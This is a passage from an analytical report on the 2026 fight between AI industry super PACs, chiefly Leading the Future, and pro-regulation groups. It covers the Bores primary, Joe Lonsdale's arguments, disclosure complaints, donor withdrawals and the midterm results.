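However, Lasher also had endorsements from Nadler and Hochul, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to support him, more than LTF spent against Bores. The race also focused heavily on Israel, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026), although most leading candidates largely agreed about it. Observers had expected Lasher to win, according to Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war...* (2026). In a race this close, the ads could have made the difference, but so could Bloomberg's money or Nadler's endorsement.

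LTF did not end up with a friendlier congressional candidate. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either on protecting children. Hashim and Irwin report that he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, told Brown and colleagues before the vote that his side would "win either way."

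### Did the attack work?

Many observers thought that LTF had only made Bores famous. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against big technology companies, congratulated him on the day the news came out. Weigel wrote in Semafor that month that LTF had picked its first target "and missed," because Bores had been far behind the leading candidates and the attack gave him a boost. After the vote, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before LTF got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning.

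The day before the primary, Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that LTF's plan had already collapsed because voters are coming to care much more about AI than about crypto. She may be right about voters, but AI was not yet a leading issue for most of them. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, cited by Rogelberg, AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked only 29th out of 39.

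Bores gained from the attention, though it is hard to say how much. He had already raised $1.2 million on his first day as a candidate, before LTF named him, and the roughly $18 million spent in his favor must account for some of his rise. Some of that money was a response to the attack. Larsen said he got involved because of "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates" who wanted regulation.

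The argument that the attack worked rests mainly on its effect on other politicians. Adam Billen, also of Encode AI, told Politico that the first ad showed legislators what would get them into trouble with LTF, and the second showed how bad the trouble would be. On this view, LTF did not need voters to care about AI and would benefit if Bores lost for any reason. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, likewise told Rogelberg that super PACs spend partly to signal to other politicians.

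There is some evidence that politicians took the campaign as a warning. Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator who keeps in touch with about 20 colleagues in other states working on technology bills, told Politico that the situation was "terrifying" and that they were "all pretty nervous." But she also said the pressure had made them more eager to help each other. Gizmodo's *The New York Democratic Primaries Are Also a Battleground for the AI...* reports Bores's claim that Democratic leaders were telling candidates in competitive races to avoid talking about AI, though this would be stronger evidence if it came from one of those candidates.

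The campaign against Bores did not deter every politician. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, had come under White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. He attacked AI super PAC money in his campaign for the state Senate and won on the same day that Bores lost, according to Axios. But legislators who quietly decided not to introduce a bill are much harder to identify than those who spoke out, so the known cases probably understate any deterrent effect.

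On balance, the attack seems to have been bad publicity for LTF and good publicity for AI regulation, but it may still have frightened some state legislators. Although Bores became nationally known and nearly won, he lost even with about $18 million of outside help, which few sponsors of an AI bill could expect to receive.

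## The public backlash and Lonsdale's counter-charge, July to December 2026

During the 2026 campaign, LTF's opponents tried to make its support a liability for candidates. QuitGPT, which organized a ChatGPT boycott, runs *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign that asks politicians to pledge to reject LTF's money. More than 50 groups support it, including Indivisible, the Sunrise Movement and End Citizens United. Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Greg Casar and Pat Ryan, all Democrats, have signed the pledge.

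The campaign's website names Lonsdale, Greg Brockman and Marc Andreessen together as people behind LTF, although Lonsdale's known gift was $250,000 and the other two were $25 million each. It also says that "ChatGPT & Palantir" built the super PAC, though neither OpenAI nor Palantir is among its disclosed donors. The website's claim that LTF wants to "destroy AI regulation by any means" seems inconsistent with some of LTF's spending. Hashim and Irwin report that in the autumn LTF spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

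The pledge is also partly symbolic. Since super PACs can't give candidates money and don't need permission to run ads, a signer can only turn down an endorsement and disown the ads. That could still matter if voters dislike where the money comes from. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis for the Intercept, mentions a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate backed by an AI super PAC. However, a rival super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, commissioned the poll, and people tend to overstate how much one fact would change their vote.

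### The Delaware companies and the covert-media allegations

In May 2026 Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog on election money, complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) that the super PACs American Mission and Think Big were hiding whom they paid. Federal rules require super PACs to disclose their vendors. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026), each committee had sent more than 90% of its spending that year to a different Delaware corporation, over $10 million in total. The two corporations were registered on the same day and listed mail centers as their addresses. If such a company hires the ad makers and pollsters, the public sees only the company's name.

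The figure of more than $30 million comes from Sledge's later count, not from the complaint. Bot Mutiny reports that by late October American Mission had paid $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group and Think Big had paid $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants, a total of $38.7 million. The payments are well established because the committees reported them, but it is not established whether the payments broke the law. LTF has defended its tactics as legal, and the FEC lacked the quorum it needs to rule on the complaint.

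Campaign Legal Center (2026) named the two committees and their treasurers, including LTF's Josh Vlasto, as respondents. Lonsdale is not a respondent. He gave his $250,000 to American Mission, one of the two committees, but there is no public evidence that he knew how it paid its vendors.

QuitGPT lists three further allegations about propaganda, which it qualifies with "allegedly." WIRED reported that the super PAC was paying TikTok influencers to stir up fear of China. Model Republic, an online publication critical of the AI industry, reported that AI bots posing as journalists wrote for the news site Acutus, and that LTF appeared to be using the site. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused LTF of running a fake Twitter account, "Jonathan Doomer," that called for political violence to discredit activists.

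QuitGPT's three accusations differ in credibility and seriousness. Paying influencers is ordinary marketing, though it misleads viewers who don't know about the payment. The link to Acutus is an inference. The fake account would be by far the most serious if LTF ran it, but the accusation comes from a group that campaigns against the industry. None of the three, as QuitGPT describes them, involves Lonsdale personally.

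In August 2026, Moore (2026) reported in *Lonsdale Nonprofit Lobbies on Defense Policy Tied to His Investments* that the Cicero Institute has lobbied Congress and the Pentagon on defense procurement under a different name. Its positions match Lonsdale's interests as an investor in companies such as Palantir and Anduril. Lonsdale founded and chairs the institute, so its lobbying supports the charge of self-interest better than his small gift to LTF's network does, though it isn't election spending.

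### What Lonsdale told the Daily Wire

Lonsdale answered the public's hostility to AI in an interview with the Daily Wire, a conservative news site. Bair's article, *Why AI Doomers Have It All Wrong*, is friendly to him, but he concedes more in it than the title suggests. He called AI "a potentially authoritarian technology in the wrong hands" and described China's use of it to track people as terrifying. He said it was "absolutely critical" to check government power and demand "full accountability for how any AI is being used by government." He wanted audits that officials "cannot get out of."

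He contrasted this with "low IQ populism," arguing that the government will eventually use AI anyway, so people who simply reject the technology will leave themselves unprotected when it does. This is a reasonable reply to someone who wants no AI at all. It doesn't answer supporters of laws like the RAISE Act, who also want protections, but against companies as well as the government. The call for audits deserves some credit, since Palantir sells to the government and strict audits could make its products harder to sell.

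Lonsdale was also fairly accommodating toward critics of data centers. He said that anyone who builds one has "got to bring your own darn energy," and he favored protections beyond current zoning rules, such as keeping the buildings far enough from homes that noise isn't a daily problem. These duties apply before any harm occurs, and he opposes duties of that kind for AI models. But he called concern about water "a fake issue," saying that golf courses probably use more and new data centers recycle theirs.

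He then said that the "whole demonization" of data centers was "obviously, China spending a lot of money on TikTok." Neither he nor Bair offers evidence for this. A covert Chinese campaign is possible, but even if one existed, it might not explain the hostility, because residents have local reasons to object. Lonsdale had just discussed several of them, and he went on to say that people "have other reasons not to trust" the industry and that someone should deal with those reasons. WIRED's report about paid influencers on TikTok is also awkward for him, because it concerned the super PAC network he had supported.

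### The oligopoly argument

The argument over AI rules changed on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic with a warning that spread around the world. *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) describes how, within days, the heads of both companies were calling for leading developers to slow down together.

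Lonsdale responded at a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, saying that "what OpenAI and Anthropic are pushing right now is very dangerous" (Brock, 2026, *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy*). He said he did not want "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy here with the government." He added, "Safety is a real thing," but urged care in responding to "fear and regulation." In 2025 he had said that large companies liked a patchwork of state laws, and he now said that the leading labs were using fear to shape regulation in general.

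Lonsdale is right that people with a stake in the leading labs pay for much of the campaign for regulation. Public First, the main network on that side, consists of a nonprofit and three super PACs. Axios reports that Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million early in 2026 and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to one of the super PACs. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave that super PAC more than $2 million. The nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to Public First's committee for Democrats in the second quarter. Sledge writes that Anthropic has barred its money from being spent on elections, but a restricted gift can free a nonprofit to spend its other money on them.

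In July, Public First's nonprofit also announced a $15 million project to persuade conservatives to support AI safeguards, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*.

The best evidence for Lonsdale's argument is probably the proposed slowdown rather than the donations. Amodei said coordination between labs would sometimes need an antitrust exemption. A few leading companies agreeing on how fast to develop a product is close to what people ordinarily mean by an oligopoly, even if they have a good reason. Large firms can also shape rules to fit what they already do. Kahn reports that Anthropic promised to host independent safety evaluators permanently at its offices. If a law later required the same of every developer, a new competitor would have to make arrangements that Anthropic already had in place.

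The argument is much weaker when applied to OpenAI, because its president is one of LTF's largest donors and the company had supported the 2025 moratorium. The money for safety groups came from OpenAI's employees, some of whom were protesting what their leaders had done. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July a group of these employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, which opposes LTF. Brock's summary, that Lonsdale was criticizing "people close to Anthropic and at OpenAI," is more accurate than Lonsdale's phrase.

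The main state safety laws are also evidence against an oligopoly, since California and New York put the heaviest duties on the largest developers. Such laws would be a poor way for Anthropic to hold back small rivals. Lonsdale's worry would be more serious if lawmakers extended the same duties to small companies or required a license to train a large model. If the danger is that a few rich people control AI policy, LTF, with its four main donors, is also an example of it.

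Lonsdale said at the event that he was "proud to be an investor in Anthropic," and Brock calls him a small investor. If regulation did entrench Anthropic in the oligopoly he warns about, his stake should become more valuable, so in this respect he was arguing against his own interest. But he also invests in many companies that build products with AI, and light regulation might be worth more to him than a small stake in one lab. His investment in Anthropic therefore makes his criticism somewhat more credible but doesn't show that it is disinterested.

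### Who spread the attacks on safety advocates

On the day Lonsdale spoke in Austin, Model Republic published a study of similar arguments online. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 Twitter posts attacking people who warn about AI. He identified dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks and sorted their posts into nine types. These included posts calling effective altruism a "doomer cult," tying AI safety to the "woke left," and arguing that existing liability law could replace regulation. Posts of each type increased sharply after Coxon's resignation.

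Johnston found that accounts linked to the industry and the White House had produced or amplified much of this material. He named LTF, Andreessen Horowitz, the pro-Trump group Innovation Council Action and the *All-In* podcast, among others. He also named several active critics with no known ties to the industry.

The study is decent evidence that LTF and its allies took a large part in the backlash, but much weaker evidence that they coordinated it. A dramatic resignation would make many people post about it in the same week without any plan. Keyword searches also find only the phrases a researcher thinks to look for, and AI sorting can mistake jokes about an attack, or criticism of it, for the attack itself. Johnston is a participant in the dispute, since he runs the Midas Project, the group behind the "Jonathan Doomer" accusation. But he acknowledges that well-funded groups also promote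 warnings about AI, and that they deserve skepticism too.

Johnston does not list Lonsdale among the most vocal accounts. Lonsdale made one of the same arguments, that safety warnings would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. But he had been saying since 2025 that regulation favors large companies, so he could easily have reached the September version of the argument on his own.

### LTF loses donors

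By then, some of LTF's most prominent backers were pulling back. LTF had said the Brockmans would give $50 million, but the second half, due in early 2026, never arrived. In June, Greg Brockman told OpenAI staff in a Slack message that he felt "terrible" about how LTF kept reflecting on the company, and that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time." The *New York Times* reported the message on September 30, according to Stan. Ten days before Brockman sent it, OpenAI had said that no outside political group spoke for it. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, attributes his retreat to pressure from staff.

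The missing gift is also a reason to be careful with LTF's announced totals, since donors may never have paid some of the money they promised.

In October, Ron Conway's aide Jay Carney said Conway regretted ever giving to LTF, according to a Politico report cited by Hashim and Irwin. The same month, LTF reported that it had received no new donations in the third quarter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Lonsdale does not seem to have said anything similar about his own gift.

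Reports differ widely on how much LTF had spent and how much it had left, mostly because they use different dates and count different committees and payments. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives the latest figures, taken partly from WIRED.

| Amount | Date in 2026 | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $31.5 million in cash | June 30 | LTF's main committee only | Axios |
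| Over $20 million in cash | Mid-October | LTF and its affiliates | Hashim and Irwin |
| $34 million in cash | Late October | The whole network, from its latest report | Bot Mutiny |
| Just over $20 million in cash | After the election | LTF | Stan |
| $28.4 million spent | Mid-October | LTF and its affiliates | Hashim and Irwin |
| $38.7 million paid | Late October | Two affiliates' payments to the Delaware companies | Bot Mutiny |
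| $7.4 million spent | October 26 | LTF, general election only | Bot Mutiny |
| About $10 million spent | After the election | LTF, general election only | Stan |
| $79 million spent | After the election | All AI super PACs, including LTF's opponents | Stan |

The $28.4 million probably includes only what the committees reported spending for or against particular candidates, while the payments to the Delaware companies also cover consulting and other costs. The two October cash figures are harder to reconcile. LTF's disclosed donors had given about $76 million, and subtracting the Delaware payments leaves roughly $37 million, so $34 million looks plausible after other expenses. A few million dollars of late advertising would bring the balance closer to the post-election figure. Hashim and Irwin may have left out a committee or used "over $20 million" loosely.

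### The November results

LTF had money left but spent little of it on competitive races. Most of its general election spending went to safe seats. The one large exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where it supported the Republican Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Stan puts the spending for Graham by two LTF-linked committees at $4.8 million. A day earlier, White (2026) reported nearly $4.1 million of AI money in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Late filings might explain the gap.

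LTF had also spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win a Republican primary in North Carolina, but she lost the general election to the incumbent Democrat, Don Davis. Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who lost his seat, but a Republican it had supported in an Alabama primary lost in November.

Some of the more striking totals from that week mostly reflect cryptocurrency spending. White found that crypto and AI super PACs together had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races, but about $64 million of that was crypto money spent in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown regained a Senate seat. His defeat in 2024 had been the main demonstration of Fairshake's method. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that such groups depend on lawmakers' fear and that lawmakers now have much less reason to fear crypto's. LTF's threats presumably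 lost some force as well.

Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress and that anger over data centers helped them. Voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. Republicans backed by either AI network generally did badly in close races, which suggests that the national swing mattered more than which network had backed them. These results don't establish that LTF's money caused its candidates to lose.

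### Where preemption stands

The election left LTF further from the federal override of state laws that it was created to win. In mid-October Hashim and Irwin judged that overriding state laws without an equivalent federal standard had become politically "untenable," and that LTF's original goal was "a long way off." From January 2027, an ordinary bill to override state laws will need the support of a Democratic Congress as well as President Trump, who has dismissed fears of an AI takeover as "a HOAX." A narrower deal, such as the bipartisan Trahan-Obernolte draft, is still possible. That draft would override only state laws on model development.

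Meanwhile, states have continued to use existing laws. In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors. Lonsdale proposes something close to this kind of after-the-fact lawsuit instead of new rules.
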